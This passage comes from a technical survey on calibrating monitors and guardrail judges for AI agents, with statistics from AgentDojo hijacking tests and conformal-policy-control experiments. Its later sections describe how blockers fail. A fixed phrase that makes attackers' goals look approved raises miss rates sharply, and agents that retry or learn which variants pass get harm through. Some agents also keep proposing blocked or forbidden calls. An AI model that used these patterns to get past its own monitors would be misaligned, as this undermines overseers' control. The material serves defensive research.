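These results come from one small model and one attack type on AgentDojo. Gao planned for at least 40 hijacked cases and got 38. The results are good evidence that a high AUROC can mislead, but weak evidence about how well activation monitors work on larger models.

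### What a limit on false alarms does to misses

All of Gao's thresholds, like the toxic-comment detector's, certify only the false-alarm rate, and the procedure does not prevent the detection rate from falling to zero.

Such a guarantee can reduce detection, as a study of email filters shows. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrated three classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails so that they would flag at most 1% of legitimate emails on average. They compared this with the usual method of picking a threshold that meets the 1% target on a validation set. Recall is the share of phishing and spam emails that the filter catches, so the miss rate is 100% minus recall.

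| | False alarms, usual threshold | False alarms, conformal threshold | Recall, usual threshold | Recall, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on such emails | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

All the conformal thresholds met the limit, but the miss rate doubled for Claude and nearly quadrupled for GPT-4o. Bista and colleagues say they do not guarantee recall and would reject GPT-4o for this use.

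The damage was so large because the two language models gave coarse scores. GPT-4o used only ten different values, so moving the threshold changed the false alarm rate in large jumps. One setting gave 1.5% false alarms, which was over the limit, and the next gave 0.1%. When the researchers averaged three varied answers for each email, GPT-4o produced 105 different scores and its recall rose to 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms. A developer who asks a language model to rate an agent's actions from 0 to 1 will probably have the same problem.

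To limit misses instead, the developer sets the threshold from the lowest scores of dangerous examples, as with driver alerts. The same minimum sample sizes then apply to the dangerous examples. The 38 hijacked AgentDojo cases could support a 10% limit on misses at 95% confidence but not a 5% limit, and using all of them for calibration would leave none for testing.

Email filters have no such shortage, since Bista and colleagues had more than 2,000 phishing and spam emails in their validation set alone. However, there would be more false alarms. Among the settings they report for Claude, the first to catch at least 95% of these emails flags 6.0% of legitimate ones.

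### How errors add up over a task

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, and a harmless task has ten steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor flags none of the steps is 0.95^10, or 59.9%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 40.1%.

Even if errors at different steps aren't independent, the chance of at least one error in a task is at most the sum of the ten per-step chances, which is 50%. The sum can't be too low, because it counts every task with an error at least once and a task with several errors several times. It is exact when no task has more than one error. If all ten errors always occur together, the chance is only 5%. A per-step rate of 5% therefore allows a per-task rate anywhere from 5% to 50%, and labelling more steps doesn't narrow that range. With 20 steps, the upper limit is 100%.

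Real errors often overlap. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) tested a program that finds names in news text, links them to database entries and assigns each a type. Kotte calibrated each stage separately to a 90% guarantee, and all three stages met their requirement on 86.5% of texts. Independent errors at the full 10% rate would give 72.9%. But when Kotte extended the program to six simulated stages, the figure fell to about 53%, as expected if errors were independent.

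For two steps, the chance of at least one error is the sum of the two error rates minus the overlap, which is the chance that both steps fail. For three steps, knowing the error rates and the exact overlap of every pair isn't enough to calculate it. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives two examples in which each step fails 50% of the time and each pair of steps fails together 27% of the time. At least one step fails 73% of the time in the first example and 96% of the time in the second.

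The same arithmetic applies to misses, except that only the catastrophic actions count. If a blocker misses each catastrophic action with probability at most β, and a task contains m of them, the chance that at least one gets through is at most m × β. For β = 5% and three catastrophic actions, this bound is 15%, or 14.3% if the misses are independent.

Usually, though, β is an average over all catastrophic actions, so tasks with many of them count for more. For example, nine of ten harmful tasks might contain one catastrophic action each, while in the tenth the agent runs a loop that tries to delete 91 files. A blocker that stops all 91 deletions and misses the other nine actions has a miss rate of 9%, yet it lets harm through in nine of the ten tasks. In general, the share of harmful tasks with a miss is at most β times the average number of catastrophic actions per harmful task. In this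 example, that bound is 9% × 10, or 90%.

The loop would also distort the calibration set. Its 91 deletions are nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than one deletion, even though their number appears sufficient to certify a 5% limit.

### One score for a whole task

A developer who wants to limit the share of unsafe tasks can divide that limit among the steps. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that if an agent takes at most H actions on a task and the miss rate per action is at most δ/H, then on average at most a fraction δ of tasks will be unsafe. The proof assumes that catastrophic actions at every step are exchangeable with the calibration examples, which is doubtful for agents because each step depends on the earlier ones. For this reason, the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that calibrating single steps better does not guarantee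 that the whole trajectory is calibrated.

The alternative is to give each harmful trajectory one score and apply the rank rule to those scores. The right score depends on what happens after a block:

- If the blocker stops single actions and the agent carries on, every catastrophic action must be caught. The trajectory's score is the lowest score among its catastrophic actions.
- If the first block ends the task, it is enough to block something no later than the first catastrophic action. The score is the highest one up to and including that action.

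Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.9 to an agent's attempt to send out a password and 0.3 to its later attempt to delete a backup. At a threshold of 0.5, a blocker that ends the task prevents both actions, but one that stops single actions lets the deletion through. Ending the task therefore permits a higher threshold, but the user then loses the whole task with each false alarm. Recorded trajectories have another weakness when the blocker lets the agent continue, because a real agent may respond to the block by trying again.

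Gao's detection rates are based on neither score. A case counts as detected if the monitor raises an alarm on any of the runs in which the agent obeyed. The monitor could have missed other hijacked runs in the same case, so the rates may overstate how reliably it would block them.

Calibrating on one score per harmful trajectory bounds the share of harmful trajectories in which at least one catastrophic action gets through. The steps within a trajectory may depend on one another in any way, but the trajectories must be exchangeable. The table shows the minimum number of examples needed for a 5% limit on tasks of up to 20 actions.

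| | Limit divided among 20 actions | Whole-trajectory calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Miss limit used in calibration | 0.25% of catastrophic actions | 5% of harmful trajectories |
| Examples needed, on average over calibration sets | 399 catastrophic actions | 19 harmful trajectories |
| Examples needed, with 95% confidence | 1,197 catastrophic actions | 59 harmful trajectories |

Whole-trajectory calibration needs far fewer examples for the same protection, but harmful trajectories can be much rarer than catastrophic actions. Suppose one action in 100,000 is catastrophic and tasks average 50 actions. If each harmful task contains one catastrophic action, one task in 2,000 is harmful, and finding 59 harmful tasks takes about 118,000 tasks, or 5.9 million actions. If each harmful task contains ten catastrophic actions, finding 59 takes ten times as many tasks.

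### Tests on whole agent runs

Several recent methods give guarantees per trajectory, and most of them limit false alarms. *E-valuator* (2025) updates a statistical test after each step and controls how often it flags a successful run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step to cross a single fixed threshold was competitive with *E-valuator* and raised its alarms earlier.

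Schirmer and colleagues also describe the version that swaps the classes and calibrates only on unsafe sequences. They knew of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed a miss rate. They tested this version on step-by-step solutions to maths problems, counting wrong answers as unsafe. The miss rate stayed within its limits, but strict limits caused many false alarms, especially on solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which gets 90% of the problems right.

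Their miss rate counts an alarm at any step as a success. That makes sense for a maths solution, where the user sees the answer at the end, but an agent may delete the files at step 3 and not set off the alarm until step 8. For a blocker, the loss has to count an alarm as a success only if it comes before the harm, as Yu and colleagues' loss for hijacked agents does.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates after each step how likely an agent's run is to fail, and tests it on four collections of runs. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold from the highest score in each of 136 to 1,111 successful runs per collection, with a 10% limit on false alarms. On new runs, the monitor raised a false alarm in 7% to 13% of successful runs and caught between 51% and 99.7% of failures, depending on the collection and on how far ahead it had to predict. Timing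 was a weakness of the simpler monitors they tested. One caught every failed run in three of the collections, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run remained when its alarm sounded. All of these are failures to complete a task, which are far more common than catastrophes.

The false-alarm rates stayed much closer to 10% than Gao's did on AgentDojo. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues tested on tasks that also appeared in the training data and, in two collections, every task was in the calibration data too. Their result therefore applies to new runs of familiar tasks, whereas Gao tested on new tasks. A developer whose users keep bringing new tasks would have to calibrate on many different tasks rather than many runs of a few. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) similarly uses one calibration score per drive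 because moments within a drive are related.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies conformal risk control to whole runs of agents that look up documents and call tools. A run fails if any step fails, even if the final answer looks fine. Like CORA's guarantee, this one limits an executed-harm rate, which here is the share of all runs that the system accepts and that fail.

Their experiments, most of them simulated, show that a filter can miss failures if it checks only the end of a run. In one, the researchers made the document search and the tools less reliable after calibration. With a limit of 8%, a filter calibrated on final answers accepted failed runs 10.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% for one calibrated on the whole run. But the two filters stopped 75% and 81% of all runs, respectively, so neither let the agent do much work. On questions from a public reading-comprehension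 dataset, the final-answer filter accepted failed runs 31.7% of the time and stopped 45% of runs. The whole-run filter's rate of accepted failure was almost zero, but it stopped 68% of runs.

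## Guardrail judges: when a block changes the agent's next action

Most tests of these filters replay recorded runs, in which a block can't affect what the agent does next. A real agent sees the refusal and proposes a different action. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Shawn Ray of Carnegie Mellon University examines which guarantees still hold when this happens. The filter in this study is usually a judge, a language model that rates how likely a proposed action is to violate a policy.

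Ray separates three settings. In the first, the rule is precise enough for a program to check without error. In the second, the rule needs a fallible judge, but the statistics are simple because the judge's blocks don't affect what the agent proposes later. In the third, the blocks do affect later proposals, and most of the usual evidence about the judge is no longer enough to determine how safe the agent will be.

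### Rules that a program can check

An assistant that sends emails and payments might have three rules. It must never email personal data to an unapproved recipient, never exceed a daily cap on transfers to one recipient, and send nothing after the user revokes its access. A program can enforce the cap with a counter and the revocation with a flag, so neither rule needs calibration, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgment.

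Ray proves that a blocker can enforce a rule perfectly, without ever stopping a permitted action, only if each violation becomes certain at some particular action. The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" doesn't meet this condition. When the agent proposes a payment, the blocker can't determine whether a confirmation will follow, and it can't reverse the payment later.

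*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) builds a blocker of this kind in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It turns the enforceable parts of customer-service policies for shops, airlines and telecom companies into 45 rules. Agents built on five Qwen models executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid when they ran without the blocker, and none when they ran with it.

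The proof covers only the rules people wrote down, and it assumes the blocker reads accurate records and sees every call. A language model that compared the runs with the full written policies flagged 9.7% of runs without the blocker and still flagged 5.6% of runs with it. Exact rules can also prevent agents from completing harmless tasks. In a separate test against hijacking, agents could read data but not change anything. This restriction reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.1% to 12.5%.

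### The best trade-off a fallible judge allows

Suppose a judge gives each action a low, medium or high danger score, with these frequencies:

| Score | Catastrophic actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% |
| Medium | 25% | 25% |
| Low | 5% | 70% |

Blocking actions with high and medium scores gives a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. To reduce the miss rate to 2%, the blocker must also stop 60% of low-scoring actions at random, which raises the false-alarm rate to 72%. No other rule based on these scores has a lower false-alarm rate at that miss rate. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best rule first blocks actions with the scores most over-represented among catastrophic actions, then works down until it meets the limit on misses.

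Ray points out that no ensemble or wrapper can improve on this trade-off if it uses the same information. More information, such as a record of who gave the agent its instruction, can improve it, but a particular judge may still use that information badly.

Ray chooses a threshold on real data by applying the rank rule used for driver alerts to known violations. This label-conditional certificate needs the same minimum number of examples, so with n violations the filter blocks everything if the target is below 1/(n + 1). The certificate also doesn't ensure that the threshold is close to the best trade-off.

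### Twenty-three judges and a borrowed guardrail

Ray had 23 language models score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models weren't consistently better. No judge was detectably better than Gemma-2-9B, whose AUROC was 0.81, but with so few instructions the comparison could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more.

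Ray repeatedly split the instructions in half for calibration. Each half contained only 17 or 18 attackers' goals, too few for a 5% miss-rate target, so all 23 judges blocked everything. With a 10% target, Gemma missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the harmless requests. The miss rate was far below the target, probably because many instructions had the same score and the threshold blocked them all together.

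The judges read only the instruction, and an attacker's goal can look like an ordinary request, so Ray also built 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted text returned by a tool in the other. A judge with seven billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as more dangerous in 116 pairs. A judge with three billion did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108.

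Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, shows that a miss rate measured on one kind of danger can carry over poorly to another. On Ray's set of tool calls, it missed 15% of violations and blocked 9% of harmless calls. On AgentDojo, it blocked 10% of harmless requests but missed 46% of the attackers' goals. That is presumably 16 of 35, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 63%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate. Ray attributes it to Llama Guard screening for harmful content, which overlaps only partly with actions that an agent has no permission to take. If a developer had used the first set to certify a 20% limit on the miss rate, the rate on AgentDojo would have been more than twice that limit.

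A small change in wording can have a similar effect. Ray added one short phrase, fixed in advance, that made each attacker's goal look approved. With the threshold unchanged, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. Gemma's rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive.

If rewording can raise the miss rate by at most a known amount η, calibrating the blocker to the original limit minus η restores the guarantee. With a 5% limit and an η of 20 percentage points, the adjusted limit is negative, so the blocker must stop every action. Testing a few phrases can't establish η, because an attacker may find another phrase that raises the miss rate more.

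### Why recorded runs can't show what a blocker will do

Even a perfect record of what an agent does without a blocker may leave its behaviour with one undetermined. Ray proves this with two imaginary agents that each propose two actions per task. The judge gives every action the same score, so it can't tell them apart. With some numbers filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. For both agents, the first action is catastrophic in 10% of tasks.
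2. If the first action runs, the second is always harmless.
3. If the blocker stops the first action, agent A proposes a harmless second action, but agent B proposes a catastrophic one half the time.

Without a blocker, step 3 never happens, so the two agents produce identical records. A developer who wants no catastrophes must block every first action, since the scores don't show which ones are catastrophic. That is enough for agent A, but with agent B it would raise the share of tasks that end in catastrophe from 10% to 50% unless the blocker also stopped every second action. Preventing every catastrophe therefore means blocking an average of 0.9 harmless actions per task with agent A and 1.4 with agent B. More records made without a blocker wouldn't help the developer tell which agent they have, because the agents differ only after a block.

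In another of Ray's examples, a retry undoes most of the benefit of blocking. The judge gives 40% of first proposals a high score, and 80% of those are violations. Of the 60% with a low score, 20% are violations. Without a blocker, 44% of tasks end in a violation. A blocker that stops high-scoring actions blocks the violating proposals in 32% of tasks, so a developer who looked only at recorded runs would expect 12% of tasks to end in a violation.

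But after each block the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score. When the first proposal scored high, 60% of these second proposals are violations, and the blocker allows them all. They add 24 percentage points to the share of tasks that end in a violation, bringing it to 36%.

A blocker that takes its earlier decisions into account can stop fewer harmless actions for the same violation rate, because it can be stricter about low scores after blocking a high one. To keep violations to 5% of tasks, it must stop an average of 0.55 harmless actions per task, compared with 1.14 for a blocker with one fixed threshold. Calculating the best rule requires knowing how the agent reacts to each block, which developers rarely know.

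### Reruns with the judge in place

Ray also tested a small Qwen agent on AgentDojo, with two judges deciding which calls could run. Each condition had 949 runs, and every run included an attempted hijacking.

| | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

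The smaller judge prevented most attacks because it blocked most calls, although it had barely distinguished users' instructions from untrusted ones. In one part of the benchmark, where no attack succeeded even without a judge, this judge cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge, which had a higher threshold, reduced attacks by less, and that reduction could be due to chance. Gemma, the reference model in the 23-judge comparison, did not significantly reduce attacks at any of three thresholds, although it blocked up to 35% of calls in the banking tasks.

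To see whether blocking also causes attacks, Ray repeated the 389 runs from the parts of the benchmark where attacks could succeed and compared the outcomes run by run. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the judge and five succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray treats the attacks that succeeded only with a judge as proof that a block can steer an agent into a different attack.

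Some of these mismatches may be random. Without a judge, the agent fell for 45 attacks on its first pass through these 389 runs and 38 on its second, so its behaviour varied even when nothing had changed. Comparing two sets of runs without a judge would show how many mismatches to expect by chance.

### Giving up, trying again and learning

Suppose a judge misses each catastrophic attempt independently with a probability of 5%, and a blocked agent tries again. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With 20 attempts it is 64%. The result depends on how the agent responds to a block:

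| After a block, the agent | Chance that harm gets through | Are its catastrophic proposals still like the calibration examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 5% | Yes |
| Takes a safer route | 5% | Yes |
| Makes fresh attempts, three in all | 14% | Yes |
| Makes fresh attempts, 20 in all | 64% | Yes |
| Learns which attempts pass | Rises towards 100% | No |

If the agent gives up after a block, the blocker checks only first attempts, which it can't have influenced. If the agent takes a safer route, the mix of harmless actions changes, so the false-alarm rate may differ from the one measured on recordings, but the bound on the miss rate still holds. The bound also holds if the agent makes a fresh attempt, because each attempt is another draw from the same population, but it applies per action, not per task.

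Exchangeability fails if the agent learns, as it did in Road Runner. An agent that tries variants at random needs 20 attempts on average to find one that the judge misses. If it remembers that variant and uses it first in every later task, the judge's miss rate in those tasks is 100%. Exchangeability also fails if a block leads to a new kind of catastrophic action, as with agent B.

When an agent keeps retrying blocked actions, the judge looks better than it is, as it did in the loop of 91 file deletions. Suppose the judge misses five of 100 catastrophic actions. If the agent repeats each of the 95 blocked actions 19 more times and the judge blocks every repeat, the apparent miss rate falls from 5% to 0.26%.

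Real agents show several of these responses. In customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, one small model made about 1.9 attempts per denied action when the blocker gave no reason, but 1.4 when the blocker named the broken rule and gave a hint. Across all five models, these explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of denied actions that the agent corrected from 5.5% to 9.1%.

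*MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeated a blocked call, or tried other forbidden ones, until they reached their step limit. In one case, a judge misread the rules and blocked 50 calls in a row. The paper's own blocker suggests a specific call that the rules would allow. The method in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) instead tells the agent to either refuse the task or propose a revised call, which the blocker then checks.

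Explaining a block helps an agent that made an honest mistake, but a hijacked agent can use the explanation to learn what to avoid. Limiting retries is safer. The blocker in *OSGuard* (2026) considers at most three proposals for the same screen. If it has an independent 5% chance of missing each harmful proposal, the chance that one gets through on that screen is at most 14%, compared with 64% over twenty proposals. Auto mode also limits retries by pausing after repeated denials.

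### Calibrating for behaviour that reacts

A developer could collect new examples while the blocker is running and recalibrate. Rahman and colleagues prove that recalibrating on labelled examples from the new conditions restores their guarantee. But the new threshold may change the agent's behaviour again, which would make the new examples out of date too.

When a block changes the agent's next action, statisticians call the effect performativity. The standard example is a bank whose lending rule changes how people apply for loans. Several recent methods give guarantees in this situation, and each needs an assumption about how strongly behaviour responds to the rule.

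Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, begin with the most cautious threshold and relax it in stages:

1. Run the system at the current threshold and label a fresh sample.
2. For each more permissive threshold, add up the average loss on that sample, a margin for sampling error, and τ times the distance from the current threshold.
3. Move to the most permissive threshold at which this total is within the limit.
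4. Repeat until the moves become too small to matter.

The assumption is that moving the threshold shifts the distribution of losses by at most γ times the distance moved, and that the developer has chosen τ to be at least γ. The average loss then stays within its limit at every threshold used along the way, at a confidence level the developer chooses. The final threshold is also not much more cautious than necessary.

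Caution makes the process slow. With a 10% limit, a 3% sampling margin and a τ of 1, the threshold can move by at most 0.07 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the sample contains no errors. If τ is 10, it can move by at most 0.007. The developer has to guess γ from knowledge of the problem, and if the sample is too small, the method never leaves the most cautious setting.

Li and colleagues tested the method on credit records, with simulated applicants who could lower their estimated risk if that would get them a loan. Each round used 2,000 labelled cases, and the loss stayed within its 30% limit whenever τ was large enough. They call this loss the type II error, which normally means the miss rate, but they average it over all applicants. Half the applicants in the data were bad risks, so the limit allowed the system to approve up to 60% of the bad risks. To bound a blocker's miss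 rate, a developer would need fresh catastrophic examples in every round. Anthropic had only 52 dangerous actions in total when it first measured auto mode.

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) requires a list of possible responses in advance but doesn't limit how strongly people respond. For a blocker, the developer would find the lowest danger score each catastrophic calibration example could get under any listed rewording, then apply the rank rule to those lowest scores. The usual marginal guarantee then holds for every response on the list at once. The responses may exploit the scoring model, but they must not change the true label.

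The experiments covered tasks such as spam filtering, with simulated senders who altered their emails to avoid the spam label. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction sets contained the right answer only 15% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the model. The new method achieved 87% to 92%. On spam filtering, where the ordinary method did worst, the new sets contained about one more label on average. There are only two labels, so many sets probably contained both and were useless. Training the model for altered emails considerably reduced the number of extra labels.

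If the real response isn't on the list, the bound loosens by the total variation distance between that response and the closest listed one. That distance can be 1, which leaves no guarantee. In the experiments, people who put in more effort than the calibration allowed for could defeat the protection.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies a system whose developers keep retraining it until its behaviour and the data settle down. The paper assumes that changing the predictor by some distance changes the data distribution, measured in total variation, by at most L times that distance. If L is below 1, a guarantee at the settled point is possible, but it requires roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as usual, which is 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9.

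Feedback increases the sample size needed. A small error in the predictor shifts the data, the shifted data add L times the original error, and the next round adds L² times. The total is 1/(1 − L) times the original error. The sample size has to grow with the square of the precision needed, which gives the formula.

If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful answers in every such environment, however much data it has. The proof compares two environments. In one, the true frequency of an event is always slightly above the predicted one, and in the other it is always slightly below. Retraining drives the first prediction up to nearly 100% and the second down to nearly 0%. At any moment the environments are almost identical, so a finite sample can't reliably distinguish them, but the correct final answers are opposite. A blocker in that position could be certain to meet its guarantee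 only by blocking everything. This is a worst-case result, so a particular agent with a high L may still be manageable.

### Would a capable agent fit these assumptions?

The strongest argument for the assumptions is that the developer controls much of how the agent responds to blocks. A language model's parameters don't change during use, so a model that keeps no memory between tasks can't carry a gap it finds in one task into the next. The developer can also limit retries, end a task after the first block, hide the scores and keep records of blocks out of later training. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend reducing L directly when it is too high. If each task starts afresh, a developer can record whole tasks with the blocker running at a fixed threshold, and those tasks are exchangeable with later ones at the same threshold, however the agent reacts to blocks within a task.

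However, the agent's behaviour may not change in proportion to the threshold. A slightly higher threshold might let through one variant of a dangerous action that the judge previously blocked. An agent that finds this variant could switch to it entirely, in which case neither γ nor L would be small.

This problem is worse when evasion is easy. In one of Mahrous and Di Pietro's examples, L is inversely proportional to the difficulty of changing one's features, and an agent can reword a command with almost no effort. Listing the agent's possible responses doesn't solve the problem either, because a capable agent may find one that nobody listed, or choose a different harmful action instead of rewording the first. Waiting for behaviour to settle is also a poor plan, since a catastrophe can happen before it does.

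The assumptions seem reasonable for an agent that forgets each task and gets few retries, but not for one that keeps notes between tasks or whose developers train it on its own blocked runs. Many real agents probably fall between these cases, since an agent that works on one task for hours has time to learn what the judge tends to block.

In a pilot, a developer could measure how the agent responds to blocks by running the same agent at two thresholds and comparing its catastrophic proposals. But the developer would need about 430 catastrophic proposals at each threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting that the miss rate had doubled from 5% to 10%.

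## Conformal policy control: guarantees for an agent whose policy changes

A developer can also leave the filter alone and limit how far the agent's behaviour may move from behaviour that has already proved safe. Prinster and colleagues do this with a method called conformal policy control. It starts from an old policy with an acceptable rate of harm and a new policy that performs better but is untested. The method uses records of the old policy to determine how much of the new policy's behaviour the agent may adopt.

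Conformal policy control guarantees a limit on the executed-harm rate, averaged over situations and calibration sets. The method has no blocker, so there is no miss rate to bound.

### Reweighting the old policy's records

The developer doesn't know how the world will respond to an action, but can compute how likely each policy is to take it. If the new policy takes an action three times as often as the old one in the same situation, each record of that action should count three times. With π₀ for the old policy's probability of an action, π₁ for the new policy's, and a loss of 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, the identity is

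average loss under the new policy = average of (π₁ / π₀) × loss under the old policy

Suppose an assistant tidies files and has three possible actions.

| | Old policy | New policy | Weight (π₁ / π₀) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a file | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 0% |
| Overwrite a file | 9% | 30% | 3.3 | 10% |
| Delete a folder | 1% | 20% | 20 | 50% |

A typical log of 1,000 actions by the old policy contains 14 harmful ones (nine overwrites and five deletions), so its harm rate is 1.4%. With the weights, the harmful actions count as 9 × 3.33 + 5 × 20 ≈ 130, so the developer can calculate a harm rate of 13% for the new policy without running it.

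### Choosing and enforcing a cap

To reduce the 13%, the method caps the ratio π₁ / π₀ at a number β. The capped policy takes each action with probability proportional to the smaller of π₁ and β × π₀.

| Cap β | Archive | Overwrite | Delete | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 35.3% | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 25.7% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
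| 0.56 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.4% |

The tightest cap reproduces the old policy. The developer starts there, loosens the cap in steps, and estimates the harm rate at each step from the reweighted log. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the estimate includes one imaginary harmful action, which here gets the largest weight any action could have. The developer stops at the first cap whose estimate exceeds the target and uses the one before it. With a 5% target, the estimate is 4.3% at a cap of 2 and 7.0% at a cap of 5, so the developer uses a cap of 2.

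Rejection sampling then enforces the cap. The program draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability β × π₀ / π₁, or always if that number is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws another before running anything. At a cap of 2, it accepts all archive actions, 60% of overwrites and 10% of deletions.

This is much like a randomized blocker that scores each action by how unusual it would have been for the old policy. The score doesn't measure danger, so a harmless new skill gets rejected as often as an equally unusual harmful action.

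### Why ordinary conformal risk control fails here

Ordinary conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Tightening the cap can violate this requirement by increasing harm, because the probability it takes from one action goes to the others. In the table, a cap of 5 raises the share of overwrites from 30% to 35.3%. If deletions were harmless, this cap would raise the harm rate from 3% to 3.5%, and only tighter caps would bring it down.

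The proof for CORA's threshold shows that the developer's setting is at least as cautious as one that meets the target. If extra caution can raise the loss, the developer's setting may still miss the target.

Prinster and colleagues construct a counterexample with three cases, four settings, a target of 10% and a maximum loss of 15%. Whichever case comes last, the procedure picks the setting at which that case has the maximum loss, so the expected loss is 15%. This happens even if the developer starts the search from the safest setting, as in their method.

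Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that the number of settings matters too. Suppose a developer with a 10% loss target tries 100 settings that each have a true loss of 20%, plus one safe setting. With 50 calibration cases, each bad setting has a 1.8% chance of passing by luck. But if the settings' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 85%, and the expected loss is 17%. With 500 cases, the problem practically disappears.

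For m settings, n independent calibration cases and a maximum loss of 1, they prove that the expected loss exceeds the target by at most about √(ln(2m) / 2n), plus a smaller term. The developer can subtract this bound from the target in advance. With 100 settings, the bound is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases, and getting it below one point takes about 32,000 cases. A target of one harmful action in 10,000 would require a bound below 0.01 points, which takes about 317 million cases.

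Prinster and colleagues rely on stability instead. Their bound is

harm rate ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where α is the target, B is the maximum loss and ε is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration example replaces another. If a typical replacement changes the cap by 2%, a 5% target becomes a guarantee of 6.9%. That may be tolerable, but a target of 0.1% becomes a guarantee of 2.1%, 21 times the target. The added term hardly shrinks when the target does. When a log contains only a few catastrophic actions, replacing one of them could also change the cap by far more than 2%.

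### Experiments with generous error budgets

Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments.

| | What counts as an error | Target | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question answering | A false claim among those kept in an answer | 20 targets from 0.5% to 10% | At or below every target |
| Active learning | Choosing a data point that breaks a constraint | 20% | Within the target on three datasets |
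| Biomolecular design | Proposing an infeasible sequence | Several, including some above 60% | Controlled, compared with over 80% without a cap |

The medical experiment tests the same search, from safe to risky settings, but without a changing policy. It uses a filter that removes doubtful claims from about 4,850 answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The share of false claims can rise as this filter gets stricter. For example, if one of an answer's five claims is false and the model is most confident about that one, the strictest filter keeps only the false claim, and the share rises from 20% to 100%. Across 25 random splits, the method kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more. A language model labeled the claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers.

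In the active-learning experiment, a program chose which data points to label next to improve a prediction model. It preferred points it was unsure about, and the researchers had made such points more likely to break a constraint. Each run started with only 48 labelled points, about ten of them for calibration, and added ten more. In some cases the capped program produced a more accurate model than the uncapped one.

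For biomolecular design, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic function imitated protein improvement. Some sequences were infeasible, like proteins that a cell can't produce. Without a cap, more than 80% of proposals were soon infeasible. Capped versions with targets above 60% found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because they wasted fewer trials.

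These results are good evidence that the method works where failures are common and each one wastes only a single trial. They provide little evidence about catastrophes, for which a target of 20% or 60% would be far too high. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation when the policy has changed several times. The researchers treated all the past policies as one mixture and estimated the largest weight from samples, so the formal guarantee doesn't quite cover the program they ran.

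### What the method assumes about an agent

The developer must be able to compute the probability of each action under both policies. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, and the developer can multiply these to get the probability of a whole text. But an agent may write 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts. If the new model is 1% more likely to write each token, the ratio of the new model's probability for the whole text to the old model's is 1.01 to the power 1,000, or about 21,000. Comparing only the final actions would avoid this, but the developer would have to add up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to the same action. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio when it can't be computed, but they acknowledge that estimation errors void the guarantee.

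The situations the agent faces must also stay the same. A new kind of hostile web page breaks this assumption, and so can the agent itself, because its earlier actions determine which situations it faces later. The Road Runner agent reached the fatal corner through a series of ordinary moves. Each move might have been only slightly more likely than under the beginner's policy, so a cap on single moves could have allowed all of them. A developer could apply the cap to whole trajectories instead, but then the ratios multiply. Twenty steps with a ratio of 1.5 each give a weight of about 3,300.

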